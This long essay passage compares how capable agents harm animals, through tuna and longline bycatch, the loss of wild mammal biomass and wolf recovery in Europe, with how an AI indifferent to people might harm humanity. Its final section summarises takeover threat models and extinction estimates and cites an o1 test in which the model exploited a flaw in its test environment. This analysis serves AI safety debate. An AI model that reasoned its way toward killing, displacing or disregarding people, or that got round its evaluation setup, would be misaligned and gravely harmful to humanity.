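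In the 1990s, Martin Hall, a biologist at IATTC, estimated that for each dolphin saved by fishing on floating objects instead of on dolphins, boats killed about 27 sharks and rays and hundreds of other large fish such as mahi-mahi. They also killed about one sea turtle for every 17 dolphins saved. Boats now kill far fewer dolphins per set than they did then, so switching today would probably kill even more sharks for each dolphin saved, unless crews have become equally good at sparing sharks.

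The catch of bigeye tuna also jumped. Longline boats used to catch almost all the bigeye in the eastern Pacific, but with the rafts, purse seiners landed an average of 55,000 tonnes a year from 1996 to 1999 and more than 95,000 tonnes in 2000. Many of these fish were too young to have bred. The tuna populations have withstood this so far, and IATTC's *Staff recommendations to the Commission* (2026) rates yellowfin, bigeye and skipjack as healthy.

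The label was only one cause of the change. Rafts are a cheap way to find fish, and fleets adopted them in other oceans where few boats had ever surrounded dolphins. But the label rewarded boats for switching to a method that kills more animals, because it gave no weight to sharks and turtles. Shoppers' weight of concern, w, was high for dolphins and near zero for sharks, so total deaths could rise while the harm shoppers cared about fell.

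Whether the switch does more good than harm depends on how much a shark matters compared with a dolphin. At Hall's ratio, and leaving out the other fish, it does more harm if a shark or ray matters more than a twenty-seventh as much as a dolphin. Sharks also breed slowly, so many species recover poorly from heavy fishing. IATTC's members rejected stronger protection for sharks in September 2025 because East Asian members resisted it, according to Mongabay's *Countries shorten tuna fishing closure at Pacific summit with few conservation wins* (2025).

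### How longline hooks drown albatrosses

A longline is a main line, often many kilometres long, that carries baited hooks on short side lines. As the crew lets it out over the stern, the baits stay near the surface for a while. An albatross that grabs one may swallow the hook, and the sinking line then drags the bird underwater. In 2011 Anderson and colleagues estimated that longline fleets killed at least 160,000 seabirds a year. Albatrosses lay at most one egg a year and many don't breed until they are about ten, so a population can shrink even if boats kill only a few per cent of the adults each year.

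Crews have three main ways to prevent this:

| Method | How it protects birds | Drawback for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Streamer lines | Bright streamers hang from a rope behind the boat and scare birds away from the sinking bait | They can tangle with the fishing gear, especially in a crosswind |
| Night setting | Most albatrosses feed by day | The crew has fewer hours in which to set hooks |
| Weighted lines | The bait sinks out of reach sooner | A weight can fly back and injure someone if the line snaps |

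Like the Medina panel, the streamer line came from fishers. Japanese tuna crews were using it by the 1980s to keep birds off their bait.

### The Alaskan trials

For *Solutions to Seabird Bycatch in Alaska's Demersal Longline Fisheries* (2001), Ed Melvin of Washington Sea Grant, a marine research programme, and his colleagues tested these methods on commercial boats in 1999 and 2000. They worked in two fisheries, one for sablefish and halibut and the other for cod. The boats set some lines with a device and others without, so the researchers could compare bird deaths under similar conditions.

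A pair of streamer lines, one on each side of the hooks, cut seabird deaths by 88–100%. A single streamer line cut them by 96% in the sablefish fishery and 71% in the cod fishery. The streamers did not reduce the fish catch. Adding weight to the fishing line also reduced seabird deaths, but by less than the paired streamers did. A machine that feeds the line out slack, which was supposed to make it sink sooner, led to more deaths.

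A pair of streamer lines cost a few hundred dollars, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service paid to give them away. Svein Løkkeborg had found in Norwegian trials in the 1990s that they also save bait. If a boat sets 20,000 hooks a day with bait at 15 cents a hook, and birds steal 1% of it, the boat loses 200 baits, or $30, a day. A $300 pair would then pay for itself in ten days of fishing. Each stolen bait also loses the boat a chance at a fish, so a captain who had done this sum would have bought the streamers even if he didn't care about the birds.

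Most of the Alaskan fleet adopted paired streamer lines by 2002, and the government made them compulsory on larger boats in 2004. In *Lessons from seabird conservation in Alaskan longline fisheries* (2019), Melvin and colleagues used 23 years of observer records and found that the number of birds killed per hook had fallen by 77–90%, which saved thousands of birds a year. These records cover ordinary fishing, so they show that the method kept working after the researchers left. But the death rate had risen again in two of the four fisheries, and a few boats killed far more birds than the rest.

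Setting lines at night reduced seabird deaths by a further 74–97% and increased the fish caught per hook by 7–11%. But as with the floating objects, it also harmed some animals, killing 40% more northern fulmars, which feed in the dark, and catching more unwanted fish.

### Why crews did without streamer lines

A crew that loses 1% of its bait to birds will hardly notice, because bait also falls off the hooks or crabs and small fish eat it. The dead birds are easy to overlook too, because a boat may set thousands of hooks for each bird it kills. A captain can honestly believe that his boat does almost no harm, even while the fleet kills thousands of birds.

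Streamers are also more trouble to use than to buy. The crew has to put them out before every set, keep them above the hooks as the wind shifts, and bring them in afterwards. If they snag the fishing line, the crew may lose an hour and some gear. A captain who has had one bad tangle could reasonably decide that $30 of bait isn't worth the risk.

It is also puzzling that many boats still set their hooks by day, since hooks set at night catch more fish. Large boats in Alaska fish around the clock. If a captain could set hooks for only half the day, catching 11% more fish per hook would not come close to making up for the lost hours over a whole season.

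The choice in Alaska changed mainly because of the short-tailed albatross, an endangered species that feather hunters had nearly exterminated. Under the Endangered Species Act, more than four deaths in two years could have led officials to restrict or close the groundfish longline fishery, which was worth far more than the bait. The industry itself asked for rules in the 1990s and then helped with the trials. The law's protection of the short-tailed albatross also benefited more common albatross species.

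### High-seas boats with few observers

Longline fleets on the high seas can use the same streamers, but hardly anyone checks whether they do. *Ecosystem considerations* (Fuller, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the eastern Pacific, IATTC requires observers on every trip by a large purse seiner but on only 5% of industrial longline fishing. IATTC's scientists have recommended at least 20% for longliners and don't consider the current coverage representative of what the fleets do. The data for 2024 were still incomplete in 2026.

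Low observer coverage can hide most deaths if crews behave better when watched. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips, and each trip kills ten birds without streamers or one bird with them. If crews use streamers only on the five trips with an observer, the fleet kills 955 birds. The observers see five deaths, and scaling up from 5% of trips gives an estimate of 100, about a tenth of the real number.

Mongabay reported that IATTC's members did not adopt a proposal for more monitoring of longline boats in September 2025, again because East Asian members resisted it. In 2026 the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF), which works with tuna companies, was still urging the commission to update its seabird and turtle rules. The existing seabird rule lets longline boats in the areas it covers choose two methods from a list. Seabird experts recommend using streamer lines, night setting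 and weighted lines together, or devices that cover the hook until it has sunk.

The same commission therefore has an observer on every large purse seiner to watch for dead dolphins, but almost nobody on longliners watching for dead albatrosses. Streamer lines are at least as cheap and simple as the methods that save dolphins. But American shoppers refused to buy tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, and no comparable boycott has threatened the longline fleets over albatrosses.

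## Wild mammals as human economies grew

Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, down from roughly 50 million in 1850, while people and their livestock weigh about a billion tonnes. Most of the decline happened because people ate the animals or turned their habitat into farms, not because the animals came into conflict with anyone over sheep or culverts. A fair test of the claim that more capable agents do less harm has to include this harm, which has grown as people have become richer. The best evidence for the claim comes from Europe, where wolves had nearly vanished from the west and centre but numbered about 21,500 across the continent by 2022.

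### How researchers weigh the world's mammals

Biologists compare groups of animals by biomass, the combined weight of every living member. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate biomass for all forms of life. It gives weights in carbon, which makes up about a sixth of a mammal's live weight. Wild mammals were estimated at 0.007 billion tonnes of carbon, people at 0.06 billion and livestock at 0.1 billion.

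Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues made a more detailed estimate in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023). They found population figures for 392 species of land mammal, about 6% of the total according to Scientific American, and multiplied each by the species' average weight. They estimated the rest with a statistical model built on those species.

| Group | Biomass (million tonnes) | 95% range |
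|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 13–38 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 | 20–80 |
| People | 390 | – |
| Livestock | 630 | – |

Some ecologists think the range for land mammals should be much wider. They multiplied the number of animals per square kilometre in local studies by the area each species occupies, and got about 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) object that researchers mostly study animals in places where the animals are common. By the critics' method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by 20 to one. Even if wild land mammals weighed five times the published estimate, livestock would outweigh them six to one.

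Estimates for the past are much rougher. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that wild land mammals totalled 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago and 50 million tonnes in 1850. Bar-On and colleagues call their estimates of life before humans "only a crude first step". *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who repeat these comparisons have largely ignored the uncertainty, and that the land may once have supported more animals than the figures suggest.

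The total mass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million today, and that of all wild mammals fell by about 70%, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Nature Asia's summary of the same research gives the decline for all wild mammals only as more than half.

A fall in biomass doesn't show how many animals died. When a farmer clears a wood, most of the animals in it die soon afterwards, and from then on fewer are born there. If only deaths count as harm, the harm is brief, but if it is bad for a thriving population to disappear, the loss lasts as long as the farm does. Biomass also counts one elephant as much as a vast number of mice, so it is a poor measure of what happens to small animals.

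### Hunting, farming and whaling

*Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* identifies hunting and habitat destruction as the main causes of the decline in wild vertebrates. Even agents with few options can do serious harm, as people did long before they had guns or ploughs. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, roughly half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out, and Bar-On and colleagues name human activity as a contributing cause.

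New inventions can undo the benefit of a harmless substitute, as they did in whaling. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps from the 1860s, but steam-powered boats and explosive harpoons let crews catch fast species that had been out of reach, and chemists later worked out how to turn whale oil into margarine. Whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the 20th century. A worldwide ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, when few whales were left to catch, and their numbers have only partly recovered.

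In Central Africa, people ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. That is more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals living in the region's forests in 2000, so hunters are probably killing the larger species faster than the animals can breed. Many rural communities there have no tradition of raising livestock or cannot get other meat. This supports the claim that more capable agents do less harm, because cheap chicken or beans might well save wild animals. But greater capability has also made hunting more harmful, since guns and motor vehicles let hunters kill more animals and sell the meat further away.

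People have taken even more from the sea. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of fish has fallen by about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, around 14 times the carbon in all living wild mammals.

### Less harm per tonne, more harm in total

Economic growth can make each unit of output less harmful while total harm rises. As an illustration, we can measure output as the combined weight of people and livestock. If we assume that the land would support 120 million tonnes of wild mammals without people, the harm is the difference between that and the actual weight of wild mammals.

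| | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals (million tonnes) | 50 | 20 |
| Missing wild land mammals (million tonnes) | 70 | 100 |
| People and livestock (million tonnes) | 200 | 1,020 |
| Missing wild mammals per tonne of people and livestock | 350 kg | 98 kg |

The harm per tonne of people and livestock fell by 72%, mainly because fertiliser, better crops and fossil fuels let farmers produce far more food on each hectare. But the combined weight of people and livestock grew fivefold, so the total shortfall rose by 43%.

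The calculation assumes that people caused the whole shortfall, although changes in climate may have caused some of the early losses. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the pattern. If the land once supported 200 million tonnes, the shortfall rose from 150 million to 180 million tonnes while the harm per tonne fell from 750 kilograms to 176.

Total harm falls only if the drop in harm per unit of output more than offsets the growth in output. If output grows by 3% a year, harm per unit has to fall by more than 2.9% a year.

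The total harm is what matters to the animals. A deer that loses its wood is no better off if the new field feeds five families instead of one. The harm per tonne is still useful for judging whether people's methods are improving and for predicting what would happen if output stopped growing. The United Nations projects that the human population will peak in the 2080s. If farmers kept raising yields after that, and people did not eat more meat, farmers could give land back to wild animals.

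### Do countries harm wildlife less once they are rich?

Many economists have hoped that growth would eventually solve the problem it creates. *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Stern, 2003) defines the environmental Kuznets curve as the hypothesis that environmental damage rises with income per person up to some level and then falls. The curve is named after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested a similar one for inequality. In the model, the farmer deciding whether to graze a new field follows such a curve as his costs fall, if his w is above zero.

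Dietz and Adger (2003), in *Economic growth, biodiversity loss and conservation effort*, looked for the curve in about 35 tropical countries between 1972 and 1992. Nobody had counted each country's species year by year, so they estimated the number from the area of forest, using the standard formula

S = c·A^0.25

where S is the number of species, A is the area and c is a constant. A country that loses half its forest keeps 0.5^0.25, or 84%, of its species. Dietz and Adger concluded that there was no Kuznets curve for species. They had expected losses to slow with rising income but never reverse, since extinct species do not come back.

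Their data don't support a firm conclusion either way. Higher income went with slightly more surviving species, which they attributed to poor data. Income averaged only about $2,100 per person, so the study provides little evidence about what happens once a country is rich. The formula also predicted that the countries had kept more than 97% of their species on average, which left little variation to explain.

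Mills and Waite (2009), in *Economic prosperity, biodiversity conservation, and the environmental Kuznets curve*, reanalysed the same data and tested for a fall followed by a recovery. They argued that a recovery was possible because species don't die out as soon as their forest shrinks. If 2.5% of the remaining doomed species disappear each year, half are gone after nearly 28 years and 90% after about 92 years. A country that replants its forest in the meantime can save some of the rest.

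Mills and Waite at first found signs of a curve, but most vanished or reversed when they allowed for fixed differences between countries, such as how much forest each had to begin with. The apparent recovery came largely from comparing richer countries with poorer ones, and there was little sign that individual countries improved as their own incomes rose.

Later studies also give the curve little support. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth*, a 2020 review, reports that two studies of many countries partly supported the curve for threatened birds and mammals, but several others found no curve, and some found the opposite trend. Dietz and Adger suggest that the result for birds reflects their popularity. That fits the model, in which wealth first helps the animals people care about most.

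In data from 141 countries, Dietz and Adger found that governments protected a larger share of their land as incomes rose, although income explained only part of the difference. Protection often seems to help wild mammals. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga*, a study of 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil, found that the sites that still had the most species and the largest mammals were in protected areas. But governments may have chosen to protect places that were already richer in wildlife.

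### Harm moved abroad

A country can also reduce harm within its borders by importing goods whose production kills animals elsewhere. Suppose a rich country has 100,000 hectares of farmland and lets half of it return to forest. It then buys the missing food from a country where each hectare produces half as much. Farmers there need another 100,000 hectares to grow it, so the world's farmland increases by 50,000 hectares. The studies of tropical forests would record an improvement in the first country and attribute the damage to the second.

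In 2012 Manfred Lenzen and colleagues linked threats to animal species in 187 countries to the goods whose production caused them. They attributed about 30% of the threats to international trade. Shoppers rarely know which field their food came from, and the people who clear the land are accountable to voters in other countries. Even people who care a great deal about their own country's wildlife may therefore do a lot of harm to animals abroad through what they buy.

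Trade can also reduce harm. If farms in the exporting country produced twice as much per hectare, they would need only 25,000 hectares to replace the 50,000 that the importer gave up. Whether imports help depends on yields and on how many animals live on the land that farmers clear.

### The return of the wolf

Wolves are the best case for the idea that rich societies become gentler. People in Europe spent centuries trying to exterminate them, and in Italy only about 100 were left in the 1970s. In *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025) estimated that the continent had more than 21,500 wolves by 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier. The increase may have been larger, because *Management Models Applied to the Human-Wolf Conflict in Agro-Forestry-Pastoral Territories* lists only about 12,400 for 2012.

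Newer figures cover single countries. Germany had at least 1,682 wolves in 2025–26, slightly more than the year before, according to Wild beim Wild's *Wolf monitoring* (2026). Euronews' *3.500 Wölfe, 19 Angriffe* (2026) puts Italy's wolf population at 3,500.

The wolves' return added almost nothing to the total weight of wild mammals. At about 40 kilograms each, 21,500 wolves weigh 860 tonnes, roughly 1/35,000 of the weight that wild land mammals have lost since 1850. Weight understates the importance of predators, which are always much rarer than their prey, but most other wild mammals have had no comparable recovery.

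### Why the wolves came back

Four changes helped wolves at about the same time, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

- **Legal protection.** Italy and other countries protected wolves from the 1970s, and in 1992 the European Union's Habitats Directive banned most killing of them across much of its territory. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery* credits the recovery of large carnivores largely to laws that limited how many people could kill.
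- **Abandoned farmland.** After the Second World War, many families left hill and mountain farms for the cities. Forest grew back, and wolves had fewer people and sheep around them.
- **More prey.** Wild boar and deer spread as the forests returned. *Wild Ungulates Constitute the Basis of the Diet of the Iberian Wolf* identifies wild boar and roe deer as the key prey for wolves returning to one part of Spain.
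- **Compensation.** Since the 1970s, governments have paid farmers for livestock that large carnivores kill.

The timing suggests that the law was necessary. Italians were already leaving the hills in the 1950s and 1960s, but wolf numbers recovered only after the government stopped people from shooting and poisoning wolves. *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to catch and sedate Italian wolves safely, attributes the earlier decline to a deliberate effort to remove them.

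In the Sierra Morena, in southern Spain, the last known wolf pack disappeared between 2012 and 2016, even though the directive strictly protected wolves there. The population was so small and isolated that a little poaching or inbreeding could have wiped it out.

The evidence for compensation is weaker. Payments for damage by large carnivores come to about €28.5 million a year, according to *Use of European Funds and Ex Post Evaluation of Prevention Measures*. Europe also has about 20,500 brown bears and 9,000 lynx, so the payments average around €560 a year for each wolf, bear or lynx. The money reduces what the animals cost farmers, but a farmer who receives it can still shoot the wolf. Sweden pays Sámi reindeer herders in advance, based on how many predators live or breed in the area. The payment does not depend on how many reindeer are lost, so herders have a reason both to tolerate the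 predators and to protect their herds.

Growing wealth and better technology clearly helped wolves return, by drawing people off poor land and making it affordable to compensate those who stayed. People didn't leave the hills for the sake of wildlife, so a society indifferent to wolves would have abandoned many of the same farms. But it would have had no reason to stop killing wolves, and some farmers would have continued. Moving to cities probably also made protection more popular, because most voters no longer owned sheep and so lost nothing when wolves returned.

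Europe's forests may also have grown back partly because people cleared land elsewhere instead. European farmers feed their animals imported soy, some of it grown on cleared land in South America. Higher yields in Europe also freed land, so imports explain only part of the regrowth.

### Weaker protection since 2025

In June 2025 the European Union moved the wolf from its list of strictly protected species to a list of species that countries may allow people to hunt. Each country must still keep its wolf population healthy, and may keep its existing ban on hunting. Supporters of the change argued that wolves were no longer rare and were killing more livestock. In *The downgrading of wolf protection in the European Union*, Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca criticise the consultation as rushed and argue that the evidence was against the change.

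The change fits the idea that many people value wolves as a species more than they value each wolf. When Italy had 100 wolves, every death brought the population closer to extinction. With thousands, one death makes little difference to the species, although it is just as bad for the wolf. A survey of 10,807 people in the European Union before the change found that they supported the recovery of large carnivores but opposed both further population growth and hunting. Where wolves still have room and prey, it may be impossible to stop their numbers growing without hunting them.

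Several governments want fewer wolves or more freedom to shoot them. The German state of Hesse is planning a wolf hunt. In *Hessens Wolfsmanagementplan könnte gegen EU-Naturschutzrecht verstoßen*, the campaign group Wildtierschutz Deutschland says the hunt may break European law. Sweden has about 355 wolves and will let hunters shoot up to 72 of them from 2 January 2027, according to Green Blog's *A record number of threatened wolves could be shot in Sweden* (2026). Sweden held licensed hunts before 2025, so the European decision is not the only cause.

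The Swedish government now treats 220 wolves as enough for a healthy population, which would allow it to reduce their number by 38%. *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned the figure of 220 in a letter to Sweden's environmental agency in November 2026. The wolves are already badly inbred, so a smaller population would be at greater risk even if hunters stopped at 220.

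## What this implies for a capable AI that does not care about people

An AI that did not care about people might kill them to stop them from interfering with it, as a side effect of industry that ruined the Earth, or to take the energy and materials that keep them alive. Greater capability would probably reduce the first danger, because a stronger AI has less to fear from people, but it would increase the other two, because a stronger AI can build more and reach more resources. A very powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, so even slight concern for them might save them. An AI with no concern at all would not make even that small sacrifice, and people would survive only if they were useful to it or not worth the trouble of killing.

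| Reason for killing | Closest case among animals | Effect of more capability if w = 0 | Effect if w is slightly above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People might interfere | Shooting coyotes before they attack sheep | Probably less harm | Less harm |
| Side effects of industry | Clearing woods for farmland | More harm | More harm at first, then less |
| Use of people's resources | Hunting whales for oil | More harm | More harm at first, then less |

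### People as a threat

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligent AI could build another. The second might be a serious rival, so the first would have a reason to get rid of those people. Soares thinks killing them would be much easier than monitoring them for ever while they tried to evade it. Wildlife Services reasoned similarly when it shot coyotes that had not yet attacked any sheep.

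Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that weak AIs have more reason to kill than strong ones. An AI that could lose a fight with humanity may have to threaten people and carry out the threats, or may be unable to make them harmless without killing them. A very powerful AI has better options. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the risk of serious trouble from people to well below one in a billion using well under a trillionth of its resources. Another reply suggests assigning several AI guards to each person, which would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

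Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, if the AIs' industry did not wipe everyone out. Failed attempts could also kill many people. The danger grows with the number of rogue AIs, because it takes only one that would gain from something like a pandemic to cause one. But an AI that still needs human allies has a reason to kill fewer people.

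In the model, an indifferent AI compares the resources needed to kill people, the resources needed to guard them and the loss it can expect if it leaves them alone. Suppose a weak AI has a 10% chance of losing 1,000,000 units of resources to human resistance, an expected loss of 100,000. If guarding people takes 5,000 units and killing them takes 1,000, it kills them. A much stronger AI might face a one-in-a-billion chance of the same loss, an expected loss of 0.001. It leaves people alone if killing them takes 1 unit, but kills them if that takes only 0.0001. Greater capability therefore protects people from an indifferent AI only if the expected loss from their resistance shrinks faster than the resources needed to kill them.

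An AI might also be weak before it is strong. Italy's wolves recovered because about 100 of them were still alive when the law changed. If an AI killed everyone while it was still weak, there would be no survivors to benefit once it was strong enough to spare people at little loss to itself.

### The side effects of fast growth

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, argues that most things a powerful AI might do would kill people as a side effect. A review of the book in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, gives the examples of an AI using the oxygen in the air for something else and doing work that produces a lot of waste heat. The reviewer finds this argument convincing but doubts that a superintelligent AI must have long-term goals of its own, which the book largely assumes.

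Waste heat would matter fairly soon if industry kept doubling. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. After 13 doublings of that rate, industry would give off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. An AI whose machines could withstand that heat would not need to stop there.

Greenblatt expects side effects like these to kill everyone if AIs hold all the power and have no reason to keep people alive, so he agrees with Soares about fully indifferent AIs. But he also thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. Christiano similarly guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

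The figure is so small because the AIs could use the resources of other stars for a very long time. If they did so for ten billion years, a one-month delay would be about one part in 120 billion of that time.

According to Greenblatt, keeping people alive in a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and scanning their brains and running them as software would take fewer still, possibly a trillionth of the AIs' resources or less. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people indoors. The American government treats wild horses in a similar but milder way. It pays to keep them alive but holds tens of thousands of them in corrals and pastures.

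### Sunlight and the biosphere

Soares also expects an indifferent AI to use living things as fuel. He recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun, so it would not spare the biosphere just because the Sun is so large. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze anyway.

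Soares puts the energy in the biosphere at about ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun emits that much energy in all directions in less than half a millisecond. Living things would therefore be useful as fuel only to an AI that did not yet have much of the Sun's output. Christiano accepts that burning them would slightly speed up the AI's development, but he considers this negligible compared with the delay from keeping the planet livable.

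Some optimists argue that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligent AI would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers them with arithmetic. The Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance D of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives this share of the Sun's light:

πR² / 4πD² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

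Leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the AI's energy supply by less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Random generosity would not help either, because Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before his money ran out, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

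People could survive on much less than the Earth's full share of sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the need of all eight billion people at 800 billion watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, growing enough for everyone takes about one part in 2,000, or about four cents on Arnault's scale. An AI with w = 0 will not give up even that much sunlight for people.

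The argument assumes that the AI wants all the energy it can get. An easygoing AI might settle for a few solar panels. Yudkowsky replies that its developer would regard it as a failure and build a more driven one, because an AI that gives up easily cannot solve hard problems and so earns less. He points to a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. Greenblatt accepts that some AIs may not want rapid growth, but says that if others do, it will happen unless the AIs either agree to hold back or fight to prevent it.

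### How much concern would be enough

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that sparing people would take few of a powerful AI's resources, but they disagree about whether it would want to. Christiano argues that the AI would have so little else at stake that even a tiny preference for or against people would decide whether it spares them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay far more than that for many goals, including preserving the environment and avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about.

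In the model, an AI that cares very little about people would still spare them if doing so took few resources. If sparing eight billion people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, it spares them as long as it values each life at more than one part in eight billion billion of those resources. The threshold is much higher during a takeover, when sparing people could make the AI less likely to win. If it lowered the AI's chance of winning everything by one percentage point, the AI would have to value each life ten million times as much.

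Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up caring about people this much, because training produces messy preferences and the AI would have dealt with people from the start. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as making it share human values fully. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy of humanity instead of keeping the original. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might still change it deeply to stop wild animals from suffering.

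An AI might also care more about the human species than about each person, as officials did with the eagles on Rat Island and the wolves in Sweden. Such an AI could keep a few thousand people alive and let the rest die.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. Some of that motivation might come from outside, for example from aliens who cared about people and would offer the AIs something in return for their survival. He puts the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance that it would protect people from the side effects of industry.

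A small motivation could fail because the AI was impatient and would give up more than a millionth of its resources to avoid a month's delay, because it was competing with other AIs, or because it never got round to acting on the motivation. People often neglect small priorities, even those that would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs running an enormous industrial expansion might do better, and he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

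| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Greenblatt's estimate of other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases where everyone does |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases where everyone dies |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry has not killed everyone | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

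Greenblatt combines these estimates into a roughly 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. He estimates that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases, so about half of all people die in expectation. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on his 85% chance that the AIs care at least a little about people. A commenter put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15%, and keeping the 20% chance that a small motivation falls short, lowers the chance that such a motivation protects people from industrial expansion from about 70% to 12%.

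### When AIs compete

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for human extinction after a takeover. A delay that hardly matters to an AI without rivals could greatly reduce a competing AI's share of resources. Suppose two AIs are equally large, double their resources every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its share drops from a half to a third, so it loses a third of what it would have had. An AI without rivals would lose a billionth from the same pause. The competing AI would have to care about people more than 300 million times as much to be willing to pause.

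Competition may also favor AIs that do not care about people. Because they devote no resources to people, they can grow faster and build more successors like themselves, until the AIs that do care control very little.

Something similar happened in tuna fishing, where American rules pushed boats into foreign fleets until the fishing countries agreed on dolphin death limits for every large boat. AIs might be better than governments at making and enforcing such agreements. But the fishing countries wanted to sell tuna to Americans who cared about dolphins, and if all the AIs were indifferent to people, they would have no reason to protect people in their agreements.

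### An AI that has a use for people

Self-interest could restrain an AI that does not care about people. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft and is better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only some of the zinc, because taking it all would drive them away. Competition between AIs therefore helps people in Thompson's model, as long as the AIs want what people produce.

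In a harder case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. It can take everything at once, or it can tax people and leave them enough to keep working. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year from people who have mostly stopped producing, and T what it gets each year from taxes. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values next year's income compared with this year's. Taxing people for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and robbing them is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

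δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 5, the AI taxes people if δ is above about 0.63. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and robbing is worth 145. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient (to have a high δ), because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

Even an AI with only one chance to take from people might restrain itself. If people produce no more than they need, there is little to steal, so the AI may have to pay in advance for anything else it wants. Thompson concludes that people face the worst outcome only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish it nor escape from it.

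The result depends on s, what the AI gets from the land once people stop working it, being small. Suppose machines could work the land instead and yield 60 a year. At δ = 0.9, robbing people and replacing them is worth 100 + 0.9 × 60/0.1, or 640, compared with 400 for taxing them. At δ = 0.99, the values are 6,040 and 4,000. Patience protects people in Thompson's version, but here a more patient AI gains more by replacing them. Whenever machines yield more than the taxes would, the AI gains by replacing people, however patient it is.

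Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at producing zinc, it may have more valuable things to do, such as interstellar engineering, and so leave the zinc to them. Yudkowsky objects that the theory shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but not that trading with a neighbour is more profitable than taking the neighbour's land. When cars replaced horses, many horses were no longer worth the hay they ate. A superintelligent AI could also build more machines whenever it was short of time, so it would not have to leave the zinc to people for long.

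Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But such an AI has no use for their payment. This case matters most for the capability claim, because the more an AI can do for itself, the less it needs from people.

Being useful also does not reliably lead to good treatment. People keep livestock because the animals are useful, and kill most of them for meat. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, though it would have a reason to keep them healthy and educated if that raised their output.

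AIs' interest in protecting their own property might not lead them to respect people's property either. They could uphold property rights among themselves and deny them to people, just as human law has for centuries protected landowners from one another without protecting the animals on their land.

### What carries over from animals

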